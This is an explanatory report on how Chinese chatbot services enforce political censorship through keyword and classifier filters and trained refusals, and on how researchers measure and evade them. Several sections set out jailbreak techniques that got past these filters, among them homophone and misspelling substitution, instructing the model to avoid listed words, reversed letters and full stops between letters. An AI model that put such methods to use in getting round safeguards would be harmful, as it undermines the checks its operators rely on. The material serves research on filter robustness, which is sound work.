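# How output filters and trained refusals resist jailbreaks on political content

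## Where a chatbot's political rules are enforced and how evasion is measured

A chatbot consists of a language model, which generates text, and the provider's software, which carries messages to the model and answers back to the user. A government that restricts political speech can hold the provider responsible for the chatbot's answers. The provider can then put filters around the model, train the model to refuse, or do both. A user who wants the withheld content may try a jailbreak, meaning a reworded prompt or a conversation that obtains it. Most measurements on political content concern Chinese chatbots.

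The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. They are legally responsible for their models' output as its producers. When they discover illegal content, they must stop or remove it and correct the model, for instance by further training. In effect, this requires them to work on both output filtering and the model itself.

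### The path of one question

In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) put 80 sensitive questions, each in three language versions, to five Chinese chatbots for *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. They decrypted the traffic between their browser and the services, and found stages that are not visible on screen. Their conference slides follow one request, for information about mass surveillance in China, through Alibaba's chatbot Qwen.

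The message first went through the input filter, a check outside the model that can block a message before the model answers. Such a check may be a keyword filter, which blocks text containing listed words or combinations of words, or a classifier filter, which uses a separate trained model to detect text in a forbidden category. The message passed this filter. Qwen then searched the web, a step the services can skip, and fetched pages from Wikipedia, Human Rights Watch and MIT Technology Review. The user's computer received the addresses of those pages before any part of the answer.

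Then the model began to write. Its training could have led it to decline (a trained refusal), give the approved account of the subject (narrative steering), or withhold the requested facts or help without openly refusing (deflection). Instead, it wrote about state monitoring, detentions in Xinjiang and street cameras, and the server sent the text to the browser a few words at a time. An output filter, a check outside the model that reads the answer during generation and can stop or remove it, cut the answer off in the middle of a sentence about cameras. The screen then showed a warning that the output "may contain inappropriate content", but the computer had already received several sentences.

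The model's training allowed the request but the filter blocked it, so a test of the model alone would have recorded an ordinary reply. All five services can block both input and output, and some also block during the search.

### Telling a filter's block from a model's refusal

Users cannot easily tell from the screen which layer enforced a rule. Ablove and colleagues found that when DeepSeek blocks an input, it shows a polite sentence with no warning, and that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao ends a blocked answer with an apology that looks like part of the reply.

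For researchers who see only the replies, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, offer a way to sort them. They analysed 156,486 replies from 14 models, mostly American, Chinese and Russian, to a bare request for information about each of 2,371 political figures. The requests came in up to six languages. About 3.3% of the replies were refusals, which they divided by form:

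| Type | How the researcher detects it | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Error refusal | The service returns a moderation error and no valid answer | A filter outside the model |
| Canned refusal | The same text recurs, word for word, in at least a set number of replies | A filter that swaps in a prepared message |
| Generated refusal | A second language model, given the person's Wikipedia summary for comparison, marks the reply as a refusal, and the wording is not a repeated one | The model's own training |

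Only DeepSeek and Google's Gemini returned error refusals. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT gave canned refusals, as did Baidu's Wenxiaoyan on rare occasions. Every model gave some generated refusals.

The last column of the table is inferred, and the evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. An error in place of text is good evidence of a filter. Repetition is weaker evidence, because a model trained on one stock apology may repeat it exactly. The generated class also includes replies that are not evasive. Noels and colleagues found that some models had only said they did not know the person, and their evaluator marked a Gemini reply as a refusal when it had explained that there are two well-known men called Michael Collins.

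Network traffic settles many of these cases. Qwen's error message shows whether the input or the output failed inspection. DeepSeek normally ends an answer with a "stop" code, but ends a blocked one with a content-filter code. Repeating the question also helps. In four of the five services that Ablove and colleagues tested, an input block recurred in all five runs, as expected of a fixed check on the same text. Output blocks did not always recur, because the model words its answer differently each time and so gives the filter different text to check.

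### Three families of attack and three kinds of user

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as a prompting attack intended to get around restrictions on a model's output. Three families of jailbreak matter most for political content. A restaurant's chatbot instructed to keep the soup recipe secret can illustrate all three.

An encoding attack changes how the text is written, for example with misspellings, homophones or a cipher. A keyword filter that lists "soup" will not match "s0up". The attack can get past a trained refusal for a different reason, which NIST calls mismatched generalisation. The model can easily read the odd spelling, but its safety training did not include examples of it.

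A role-play attack gives the model a persona, a fictional setting or another identity. For example, the guest asks for a story in which a retired cook recalls his soup recipes. NIST classifies this as a competing objectives attack, because the model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse. The attack barely changes the vocabulary of the answer, so an output filter that looks for "soup" can still catch the cook's recollections.

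A multi-turn attack spreads a forbidden request over several messages, each milder than the final aim. For example, a user seeking a soup recipe that the chatbot is meant to refuse might ask which vegetables are in season, then which of them suit a broth, then how much of each to use. A filter that checks one message at a time may miss the attack because no single message resembles the forbidden request.

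How much this matters depends on whether a user asks plainly and accepts the first reply or rewords the question and tries again. Both kinds of user have only what NIST calls query access, which means they can send messages to the service but cannot change it. Every message passes through whatever filters the provider runs. The provider can also act on what it sees, and the Interim Measures require it to warn, restrict or suspend users who use the service for illegal purposes.

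A third type of user has the model's files, which NIST calls model control. Many Chinese developers publish open weights, model files that anyone can download, run and alter. The provider's filters do not come with these files, and further training can remove the refusals. In an early comparison from 2024, *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, Yu put the same questions to three models on Chinese platforms and on Hugging Face, a public site for model files. On Hugging Face, Alibaba's model defended the right to mock national leaders, but on the Chinese platform it answered that this depends on the type of regime. The two copies may have differed in more than their filters, so we cannot tell from this comparison which layer changed the answer.

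### What the rates measure

The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of questions that a chatbot declines to answer when they are asked without any attempt at evasion. It does not measure how well those refusals resist jailbreaks. Two chatbots could each refuse 40 out of 100 questions, even if one answers after the first misspelling and the other still refuses after fifty rewordings.

A chatbot's resistance to jailbreaks can be observed only when it is attacked. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of requests for which an attack obtains the withheld content. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is slightly misleading, because the rate counts the requests for which an attack eventually succeeded and ignores how many attempts failed along the way.

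The attack success rate can also credit an attack with answers the chatbot would have given without it. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a set of 160 supposedly forbidden prompts on which models complied 31% to 52% of the time with no attack. Of the ten prompts on political activities in that set, they judged that only one would clearly break the company policy it was meant to test. The conditional rate better describes the attack's effect because it counts only requests that the chatbot refused at first. If a chatbot answers 60 of 100 questions when asked plainly and 70 under attack, the attack success rate is 70%. If the ten extra answers all come from the 40 refused questions, the conditional rate is 25%.

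Chance complicates both figures. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. One study that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined used 392 responses per prompt. With that many tries, a 1% chance of success per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova's team also sent the 160 plain prompts to Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes the wording highly random, and got at least one compliant answer for 83% of them. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, using a slightly different way of judging success. Repeated tries may therefore account for much of the success credited to jailbreak methods.

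The conditional rate can have the same error. If a chatbot randomly refuses certain questions half the time, a researcher who asks each question once, keeps the refused ones and then tries a rewording that has no effect will still record a success rate of about 50%. Researchers can avoid this error by asking the plain question as many times as they try the attack.

Measuring evasion also requires a judge, human or automated, to decide whether each attempt succeeded. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) compares several procedures. The crudest counts a reply as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. Others use a classifier, or grade how specific and convincing the answer is. The judge's errors carry over into the measured success rate. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes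 that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems with the same true rate of 50% are measured at 60% and 46%, although the judge is right 80% of the time on each.

The phrase check is especially unreliable on political content. A reply that recites the official account contains no apology, so the check scores it as a successful jailbreak, or as an answer in a plain audit. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that deflecting or qualified replies made up 23% of Chinese-language answers to political requests and 2% of English ones, so counting only explicit refusals understates the restriction in Chinese.

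Comparing attacks step by step gives more information than a single total. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) tests each question in its original form, then with a rebellious persona added, then with both the persona and an instruction to answer. This lets researchers see whether the persona or the instruction makes the attack succeed.

### The baseline: plain questions to Chinese and other models

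In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 plain questions on Chinese politics to nine models, four from China and five from the United States, some in 2023 and some in 2025. The questions drew on events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. For most models, they asked every question in 100 separate conversations, which reduces the effect of chance. They identified refusals using stock phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot" and a length limit, a method that agreed with human and model evaluations more than 90% of the time.

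| Model | Origin | Refusal rate, questions in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% |
| Five Llama and GPT models | United States | 0% to 2.8% |

Refusal rates also varied widely among the Chinese models. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. (Ernie Bot was tested only in Chinese.) This is evidence against Chinese-language training text alone explaining the refusals. The gap between the Chinese and American models also narrowed considerably on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply weaker or more cautious in general.

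When the models did answer, they were sometimes wrong. About 22% of DeepSeek's replies were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist.

Pan and Xu warn that their study is observational and does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, the least restrictive of the four models, dates from before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. That fits a regulatory explanation, but ChatGLM's university origins could explain its openness equally well. The study also cannot show how much each layer contributed to the figures. The researchers reached the models through programming interfaces, which may not behave like the public apps, and in manual tests they found that a service had shut down and deleted whole conversations. They did not test any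 jailbreaks, so the 60% for BaiChuan is not evidence that it is harder to jailbreak than ChatGLM.

Newer Chinese models may be refusing less often and instead steering answers toward official messaging. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, reports an April 2026 test of four recent Chinese models on the politics and culture of 37 countries and territories. On the ten topics that triggered official Chinese messaging most, it displaced much or all of the answer in 24% of English replies and 59% of Mandarin ones. The test ran each question once per language, through a reseller that may add its own instructions, and another language model scored the replies. A shift from refusing to steering is still plausible, because the official test for Chinese services accepts either a refusal or an answer within approved bounds.

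## Keyword filters on questions, searches and answers

Keyword filters on Chinese platforms often look for combinations of words as well as single terms. *Missing Links* (2023), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, gives the example of a rule made up of "Xi", "Jinping" and "gif". On the messaging app WeChat, such a rule blocks any message that contains all three words in any order, so it blocks "gif of Xi Jinping" but not "Xi gif". Other systems may require the words to appear in a set order.

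Keyword combinations let a company forbid a subject without forbidding the ordinary words people use to discuss it. In *Service-Level Censorship*, Batke and Edelson quote a content reviewer at a Chinese search engine who said that "concentration camp" is sensitive only when it appears with "Xinjiang".

Filters that block combinations of keywords still match words regardless of what the sentence means. Citizen Lab's *One App, Two Systems* (2016) tested 26,821 terms in WeChat group chats and found 174 triggers, made up of 95 phrases and 79 combinations. One combination was "June 4" (the date of the 1989 crackdown in Beijing), "student" and "democracy movement". WeChat therefore blocked a test message in which a student mentioned a June 4 birthday and a book about democracy movements. It delivered all three terms when they were sent separately.

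### Why the platforms already had word lists

Chinese internet companies built these lists because the government holds them responsible for what appears on their platforms. It can fine a company that controls content poorly or revoke its business licence. According to Batke and Edelson, search engines have suppressed results for certain word combinations since the early 2000s, and blogs, forums and chat apps had automated filters by the end of that decade. The government issues orders about particular cases but no complete list, so each company writes its own and may block borderline content. Batke and Edelson argue that withholding a complete list makes sense for a government that wants strict control, since companies could use any gap in it as an excuse. By 2023, Citizen Lab had found more than 60,000 rules on eight search platforms, including Baidu's search engine and ByteDance's video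 app Douyin.

Baidu, ByteDance and Alibaba released their first public chatbots in August 2023, after years of running such filters. Word lists also suit chatbots because staff can change a list much faster than they can retrain a model. For example, at the G20 summit in Hangzhou in September 2016, President Xi Jinping misread a line of his speech and called on governments to "loosen clothing" instead of being lenient to farmers. Citizen Lab found WeChat blocking the phrase on 6 September, the day after the summit ended. Batke and Edelson describe a similar routine for chatbots at the software company Qihoo 360, whose system checks questions and answers for sensitive words and disconnects the chat when it finds one. Human reviewers also read chats and update the list.

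### Homophones on Weibo

Many Chinese characters sound alike, so a writer can replace a listed word with other characters that readers will recognise by sound. Users of the microblogging site Weibo wrote "river crab" for "harmonise", which is slang for "censor".

*Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert, 2015) describes a program that replaces each censored keyword with a homophone picked at random from 20 candidates. Random choice produces thousands of variants, which are harder for a censor to list than one popular pun. The researchers took 608 posts that Weibo had censored and posted each one twice from new accounts, once unchanged and once with homophones.

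The homophones delayed removal, but after 48 hours about 41% of the published posts in each group had disappeared. Among posts that Weibo removed individually, the altered ones had lasted 3.94 hours on average and the originals 1.3 hours. This comparison covers 177 altered posts but only 31 originals, because most of the missing originals disappeared when Weibo shut down the accounts that posted them. For 605 of the 608 altered posts, most of the native speakers who read the post reported no difficulty.

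Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues estimated that blocking homophones of 422 keywords would also block nearly 20 million innocent posts a day, about a fifth of Weibo's traffic. Checking those posts by hand would take about 15 hours of work per keyword per day.

Platforms have improved their filters to catch coded language. Batke and Edelson report that by 2021, Baidu and WeChat's owner Tencent had begun to check for homophones, which then lost most of their value for evading filters. In a 2022 notice, translated in Language Log's *"Grass Mud Horse" and other homophonic puns threatened with extinction*, Weibo promised to refine its keyword identification model and clean up deliberately misspelled words. Well-known codes also end up on keyword lists. Ablove and colleagues found in 2025 that DeepSeek's input filter blocked "The Song of Grass Mud Horse", whose title puns on an obscene insult. Four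 chatbots blocked a question about "May 35th", a way of writing June 4.

Evading keyword filters is more rewarding on chatbots than on social media. A Weibo post deleted after four hours has reached only some of its possible readers, but a chatbot user reads the answer within seconds, so deleting it later doesn't prevent them from seeing it. Also, only the model needs to understand the disguised wording, and it can interpret very odd spelling.

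### Five chatbots in March 2025

The traffic study by Ablove and colleagues covered Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi. Three experts on Chinese information controls helped write 80 questions, each with versions in English, the Simplified characters of mainland China and the Traditional characters of Taiwan. Between 9 and 16 March, the researchers put all 240 versions to each service five times, for a total of 6,000 conversations. A program typed the questions into the services' web pages at a realistic speed and opened a new chat for each, so that earlier messages could not affect the result.

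To locate each block, they compared the text the browser received with the text it displayed, and looked in the traffic for the signal that had stopped or replaced the answer.

| Service | Questions blocked at least once, of 240 | Share | Stage with the most blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | 78% | Output (79% of its blocks) |
| Kimi | 117 | 49% | Output (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 88 | 37% | Output (62%) |
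| Qwen | 62 | 26% | Input (74%) |
| Doubao | 14 | 6% | Input (89%) |

A question counts as blocked if it was blocked in at least one of five runs, so these counts overstate how often a user would be blocked on a single try. Baidu-Chat blocked 78% of the questions at least once, but only 42% of its conversations (504 of 1,200). Doubao's low count does not make it the most open service, because the count excludes narrative steering and trained refusals, which were inconsistent in the same study.

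The researchers connected from the United States. In February 2025 they had also tried the services from public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, where the filters worked the same way. They did not test from mainland China, where the filters could differ.

Only DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao had input blocks that recurred in every run. Baidu-Chat blocked a question at this stage just once and usually intervened later.

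The filters block different questions in different languages, which suggests that they use word lists. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same questions in Simplified and Traditional Chinese but a largely different set in English. Qwen blocked two questions about disputed sovereignty in English but usually answered both in Chinese. Kimi blocked "Who is the leader of China?" in Simplified characters but not in Traditional ones. A word list with only the Simplified spelling would miss the Traditional one, while a filter based on meaning would probably treat them the same.

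Ablove and colleagues also split the blocked questions into names and phrases and sent each one to the services separately. Every blocked question contained at least one word or combination of words that triggered the filter by itself. This is good evidence that the filter matches words, but a classifier could also block consistently and react strongly to a few words.

Output filters blocked the answer in all five runs for only 29 (8%) of the 349 output-blocked questions, counting a question once for each service that blocked it. A filter can be inconsistent and still stop many answers. If it stopped 60% of the answers to a given question, it would stop all five only about 8% of the time.

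How often the output filter blocks a repeated question depends partly on the subject. An answer about the Chinese leadership will almost always contain Xi Jinping's name, but an answer about internet controls may or may not contain a listed phrase. For most of these questions, a user could therefore get past the filter by asking again, without a jailbreak, although another layer might still withhold the answer.

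Kimi made 32% of its blocks after the web search and before the answer. Baidu-Chat blocked both before and after its search results arrived. Excluding input blocks, DeepSeek answered 22% of questions when it completed a search and 88% when it skipped the search. The retrieved pages may have brought blocked keywords into its answers, or DeepSeek may have searched more often on sensitive subjects. Qwen and Baidu-Chat, however, answered more often after a completed search.

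### What reached the user's computer

Part of Qwen's answer about mass surveillance reached the user's computer before the filter stopped it. Ablove and colleagues found such leaks in all five services. A provider could prevent them by holding back each answer until the filter had checked it, but every user would then wait longer.

DeepSeek's and Qwen's blocked answers were, on average, nearly as long in the network traffic as complete ones. Kimi's were more often cut short. Baidu-Chat sent the whole answer and hid most of it in the browser. In one example from Ablove and colleagues' slides, the screen showed one sentence about Mao Zedong's Cultural Revolution, but the computer had received several paragraphs, including a passage on how Mao used the movement to consolidate his power.

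Search results also leaked, because a block after the search came too late to withhold the links. Kimi returned an average of 27 links per question and Qwen about five. Seven of the 33 most common sites in the results, including Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, are inaccessible from mainland China, so a user there might learn that a page exists but be unable to open it.

Most people can make little use of the leak. On DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, the answer sometimes appears briefly before the service removes it, so a quick reader may catch part of it. To recover the rest, or the hidden text on Baidu-Chat, someone has to inspect the data the browser received.

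### How misspelling and substitution got past the filters

Ablove and colleagues then tried to get past the filters for every question the filters had blocked, which included 41 different questions for the input filters and 197 for the output filters. They succeeded with all of them.

To get past an input filter, the researchers first identified the words that triggered it. Software picked out the names of people, places and organisations, and the experts chose the terms for the 27% of questions that contained no such names. The researchers sent the terms to the service alone and in every combination. They altered the blocked terms, changing characters in English and using homophones in Chinese, until the service accepted them, then put them back into the question. As with "s0up" in the restaurant example, the altered words no longer matched the list, but the model could still read them.

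The homophones worked even though Baidu was checking for them in its other products by 2021. Baidu-Chat may use a different filter, or the researchers may have found variants that the check did not cover.

An output filter is harder to evade because it checks text written by the model rather than the user. Changing the question is not enough if the model answers in standard spelling. The researchers therefore asked the experts which sensitive words a good answer would contain, and instructed the model to use substitutes for them or, where that was not possible, to misspell every word. The model followed these instructions, and the filter found no words from its list in the answers.

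Output evasion depends on the model's ability and willingness to follow instructions. A weak model might forget the substitution halfway through and write the listed word. Developers train their models to follow instructions reliably, which makes this kind of evasion easier. The instruction can also set off the input filter, since it has to mention the words that the model should avoid. Of the final prompts, 36% contained at least one term that the input filter blocked, which suggests that the two filters share part of their lists. The researchers had to disguise those terms too.

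The perfect score on the 41 input-blocked questions is strong evidence, because in four of the services the plain versions had failed every time and chance cannot explain the change. The perfect score on the 197 output-blocked questions is weaker evidence, because many of them would sometimes have passed unaltered and part of the success may be luck. In both cases the researchers kept adjusting the questions until something worked. Their results show that every question could get through, but don't measure how often an ordinary user would succeed in one or two attempts.

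In one attempt on Kimi, the researchers hid a reference to "Tank Man", the lone protester of 1989, by reversing the letters. The question passed the input filter, but the model decoded the phrase and searched for it in plain spelling, and Kimi blocked the conversation after the search. Turning off web search avoided this second filter.

Users had found a similar weakness in DeepSeek V3 a few months earlier. The Decoder's *Deepseek's V3 is the latest example of state-controlled censorship in Chinese LLMs* (2024) reported in an update of 29 December 2024 that they could get more critical answers by asking the model to put full stops between letters. One was a detailed Western account of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The full stops break up every listed word in the answer, as misspelling does.

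The unusual format may have both broken the keyword match and weakened the model's trained habit of giving the approved account. Without the trick, The Decoder had received sanitised accounts of Tiananmen, which a filter that only blocks text could not have written. The evidence for the trick is a screenshot from the discussion site Reddit, so there is no success rate to compare with the later tests.

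### What matching words costs

In one test, Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen, "Who is the leader of China?" Qwen answered that Xi Jinping was the president and held significant influence through his position in the Communist Party. The answer contained no criticism, yet the service replaced it with a warning about inappropriate content. DeepSeek blocked its own answer to the same question in at least four of the five runs in each language.

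A keyword list cannot distinguish an insult to Xi from a correct answer about his office, because both contain his name. Listing the name blocks many insults but also a great deal of harmless text. If a provider leaves it off, it has to predict every insulting phrase. The legal risk favours the longer list, because a missed insult could bring a fine, while a blocked answer only annoys a customer.

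Older platforms made the same kind of mistake. Weibo restricted search results for the English word "potato". Citizen Lab found that the cause was the word's first three letters, "pot", which is slang for marijuana. Journalists could easily have linked the restriction to a Chinese nickname for the Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau instead. After the e-reader company Boox replaced an OpenAI model with a Chinese one, its assistant blocked mentions of Winnie the Pooh, whom internet users have compared to Xi.

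Content filters seem to block few legitimate questions in ordinary business use. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, asked 20 models about items in company annual reports, such as total revenue and cash flow. Filters on the Chinese models refused legitimate questions in 0.08% of attempts, sometimes for no clear reason. The refusals depended on the access route as much as on the model, which is consistent with filters in the service causing some of them. Ablove and colleagues found much higher rates using questions they chose because they were sensitive.

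### Role-play and multi-turn attacks on a word list

Role-play does little against a filter that checks only words. If a user adds a persona to a blocked question, the filter still finds the listed words. The message may get through if the user leaves out the names and uses a fictional setting to imply the event, but the output filter can still catch the answer, as it could with the retired cook's recollections. To get past both checks, the user would have to combine the role-play with an encoding attack.

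WeChat's handling of the June 4 combination suggests that spreading the request over several messages is more promising, at least on the input side. Chatbot users have a further advantage because the model can draw on earlier messages. Once a user has introduced the subject in disguise, later questions can refer to it as "it" or "that year" and contain no listed words. An instruction to use substitute words can also apply to later answers.

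Splitting a keyword combination across several messages may fail if the filter checks those messages together. Ablove and colleagues used a new chat for every question and did not test long conversations or role-play, so the perfect scores they reported apply only to encoding attacks. Their traffic data shows that when Baidu-Chat blocked a question before searching, it set a field called "needClearHistory". The name suggests that the service may discard earlier messages after a block, which would force a user to start a multi-turn attack again.

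### Changes since March 2025

The services have changed since Ablove and colleagues began their work. Their slides note that Alibaba opened Qwen to the public after offering it only through a business console, and that Kimi began accepting Google logins. Baidu-Chat started hosting DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. Changing the model can change how many answers the filter blocks, even if the filter stays the same, because the new model words its answers differently. The researchers also warn that the leaks may not last.

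In late 2026, 20 months after the traffic study, at least one service, DeepSeek, could still show sensitive material before removing it. For *The answers that disappear* (2026), AIthropology Lab asked DeepSeek in Spanish on 17 November whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. DeepSeek displayed its reasoning, found 29 search results and began to summarise reports about closed accounts and an official campaign against "extreme feminism". Within moments, a one-line refusal replaced all of this. The lab tested nine models on a single night and saw text disappear twice, so the test doesn't give a reliable rate.

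## Classifier filters that judge meaning

A classifier filter can block a forbidden idea even when the text contains no word on a blocklist. It is usually a small language model trained on examples of permitted and forbidden text. Because it learns from whole sentences, it could in principle distinguish an insult to Xi Jinping from a correct statement of his title.

### Scores and thresholds

Suppose a guest asks the restaurant's chatbot how the chef makes the first course. The message doesn't contain "soup", so a keyword filter lets it through. A classifier filter scores the whole message from 0 to 1 in each category it covers, perhaps 0.8 for secret recipes and 0.02 for insults. If the provider set the recipe threshold at 0.7, the software blocks the message. It could also show a warning or send the message to a slower, more accurate check.

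*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) explains how to obtain a score from Llama Guard, Meta's filter, which labels each text "safe" or "unsafe". The score is the probability that the filter assigns to "unsafe", so a text labelled "safe" with a probability of 0.8 has a score of 0.2.

The threshold determines which mistakes the filter makes. In this invented example, 100 of 10,000 messages are forbidden:

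| Threshold | Forbidden messages blocked | Forbidden messages missed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 30 | 99 (1%) |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 396 (4%) |

Lowering the threshold catches 20 more forbidden messages but blocks 297 more harmless ones. Most blocked messages are harmless at either setting because forbidden messages are rare.

Developers often report an F1 score, which combines recall (the share of forbidden texts that the filter catches) with precision (the share of blocked texts that are forbidden). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), usually multiplied by 100. The score depends heavily on the ratio of forbidden to harmless texts in the test. With the threshold at 0.5, the example filter scores 31, but it would score 93 on a test with equal numbers of forbidden and harmless messages.

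### Finished and unfinished answers

Some classifiers judge a complete answer, while others check it during generation. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, an open-weight filter released in September 2025, comes in both forms. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a generative version that judges a whole text and a streaming version that judges each token (a word or part of a word) as the chatbot produces it.

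A provider could run the generative version repeatedly during an answer, but each run would have to process the text from the beginning. Checking a 320-token answer every 32 tokens would mean processing 1,760 tokens in total, while the streaming version processes each token once. The streaming version flags the answer only after two suspicious tokens in a row, which reduces false alarms from a single odd word.

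To train the streaming version, Zhao and colleagues needed to know where each bad answer turned bad. They cut the answers off at successive tokens and had several models continue them. They marked a token as the start of the problem if at least 85% of the continuations from that point were unsafe or controversial and another model judged the text up to there unsafe.

They then compared the filter with human annotators on 813 answers. In about 86% of cases, the first token it flagged was in the sentence where the annotators thought the problem began. Detection was harder when the text included the model's reasoning before the answer. In 569 such cases, the filter caught the unsafe content within 128 tokens about 67% of the time. A user could read several sentences in that many tokens, so streaming checks would shorten leaks like the one from Qwen but not prevent them.

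In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues delayed the output by holding back 40 tokens at a time. When the filter found a problem, the system discarded the text and had the model try again, up to five times. This raised the share of safe answers, as judged by a model, from 47.5% to 85.7% and added an average wait of about 70 tokens. The experiment did not focus on politics, but a political filter could work the same way, and users might never see any text disappear.

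Judging unfinished text also makes filters less accurate. *FreoStream* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that streaming filters often block harmless text on sensitive subjects and become less reliable under jailbreaks.

### Qwen3Guard's political category

Qwen3Guard covers violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, self-harm, unethical acts, copyright violation and "Politically Sensitive Topics". It also looks for jailbreaks in users' messages. Zhao and colleagues define the political category narrowly, as deliberate false information about governments, history or public figures that is "demonstrably untrue" and could deceive or harm the public. That definition would permit a truthful account of the 1989 crackdown.

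The filter may not follow the definition closely. Its built-in instructions give only the category's name, so its behaviour depends largely on the training examples. Zhao and colleagues used more than 1.19 million examples, about 27% of them in Chinese. They had language models write many of the prompts around keywords for each category, and added missing labels with Alibaba's own Qwen models. They also paired dangerous requests with similarly worded harmless ones, such as making a bomb and making a cake, to keep the filter from reacting to single words.

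The filter labels each text safe, controversial or unsafe. The researchers trained a strict and a lenient classifier and labeled examples controversial where the two disagreed. A provider can run the filter in strict mode, which treats controversial texts as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats them as safe.

Zhao and colleagues tested the political category on their own Chinese-language collection of 1,412 prompts and 4,038 answers. The table gives F1 scores for the largest versions of Qwen3Guard and the best earlier filter:

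| Filter | Prompts, strict | Prompts, loose | Answers, strict | Answers, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, generative | 88.6 | 72.3 | 90.4 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming | 88.9 | 73.6 | 90.9 | 70.5 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen (one mode) | 48.3 | – | 46.5 | – |

A filter that blocked every prompt would score 76, because 61% of the test prompts count as harmful, so the prompt scores are less impressive than they look. The generative filter scores above 76 in strict mode and below it in loose mode. The gap between the modes also means that the filter labels much of the forbidden political material "controversial". On the Chinese version of WildGuard, a general safety test, the modes differ by only about three points.

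The other filters' low scores partly reflect different rules. Their developers may never have intended to block the material that Alibaba considers harmful.

Chu and colleagues, who work for the Taiwanese company Chunghwa Telecom, tested Qwen3Guard on 665 prompts drawn mostly from Taiwanese chatbot conversations and forum posts. In strict mode, it blocked 21 of the harmless prompts (3.9%), about three times as many as in loose mode. Of those 21, 18 involved politics. One asked a chatbot to speak as Taiwan's president Tsai Ing-wen and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine. Nothing in that request is demonstrably untrue, so the filter seems to block more than its definition covers. However, the test was small, and Chu and colleagues were comparing Qwen3Guard with their own filter, which they had trained on similar data.

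*InfoOps Bench* (2026) could provide a more direct test of whether Qwen3Guard blocks claims because they are false or because of their subject. It contains 50 claims that are critical of China but factually grounded, including that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. A filter that blocks only falsehoods should let these claims through. The paper used them to test chatbots and concluded that political censorship accounted for part of the low scores of two Chinese labs.

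An independent test found a large drop in accuracy on unfamiliar attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten filters on 1,445 English prompts. Qwen3Guard had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It was right on 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 new ones, most of which hid a harmful request in a plausible business or research setting.

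The filter may have seen the public prompts during training, or the new ones may have been harder. Young wrote the new prompts, ran each one once and did not focus on politics. The result is a reason for caution about scores on familiar tests, but it provides little evidence of how often the political category fails.

It is also unclear whether Alibaba's own chatbot uses Qwen3Guard. Ablove and colleagues recorded Qwen's traffic six months before the filter's release.

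### Does DeepSeek's filter react to framing?

Gazzetta's *A Chinese AI censors by coordinates, not keywords* argues that at least one Chinese service already filters by meaning. In November 2025, the newsletter asked DeepSeek hundreds of questions about labour rights in Traditional Chinese. DeepSeek sometimes began an answer, then deleted it. Gazzetta rewrote the same content in different ways and reported four patterns:

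| Usually passed | Usually blocked |
|---|---|
| Social pressure as a technical problem | Social pressure as a threat to those in power |
| Strikes and walkouts | Independent unions and lasting movements |
| What an official complaint channel does | The claim that such a channel is calculated theatre |
| Better pay within the existing system | Changes to the political rules |

Gazzetta infers from the deletions that one system writes the answer and another checks it. The content-filter code that Ablove and colleagues found in DeepSeek's blocked answers supports this inference.

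The evidence that the filter judges meaning is much weaker, because the texts in each published pair differ in many words. In the first pair, the blocked text mentions "regime collapse" and a frightened ruler, while the permitted text compares society to a slow-cooked soup. A keyword filter that blocks "regime" together with "collapse" would also block the first text and permit the second. Gazzetta also found that replacing "independent unions" with "collective action" helped content get through, as we would expect from a word list.

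The word "strike" passed the filter in some sentences and not in others, so the filter does not simply ban the word. It could still be blocking certain combinations of keywords.

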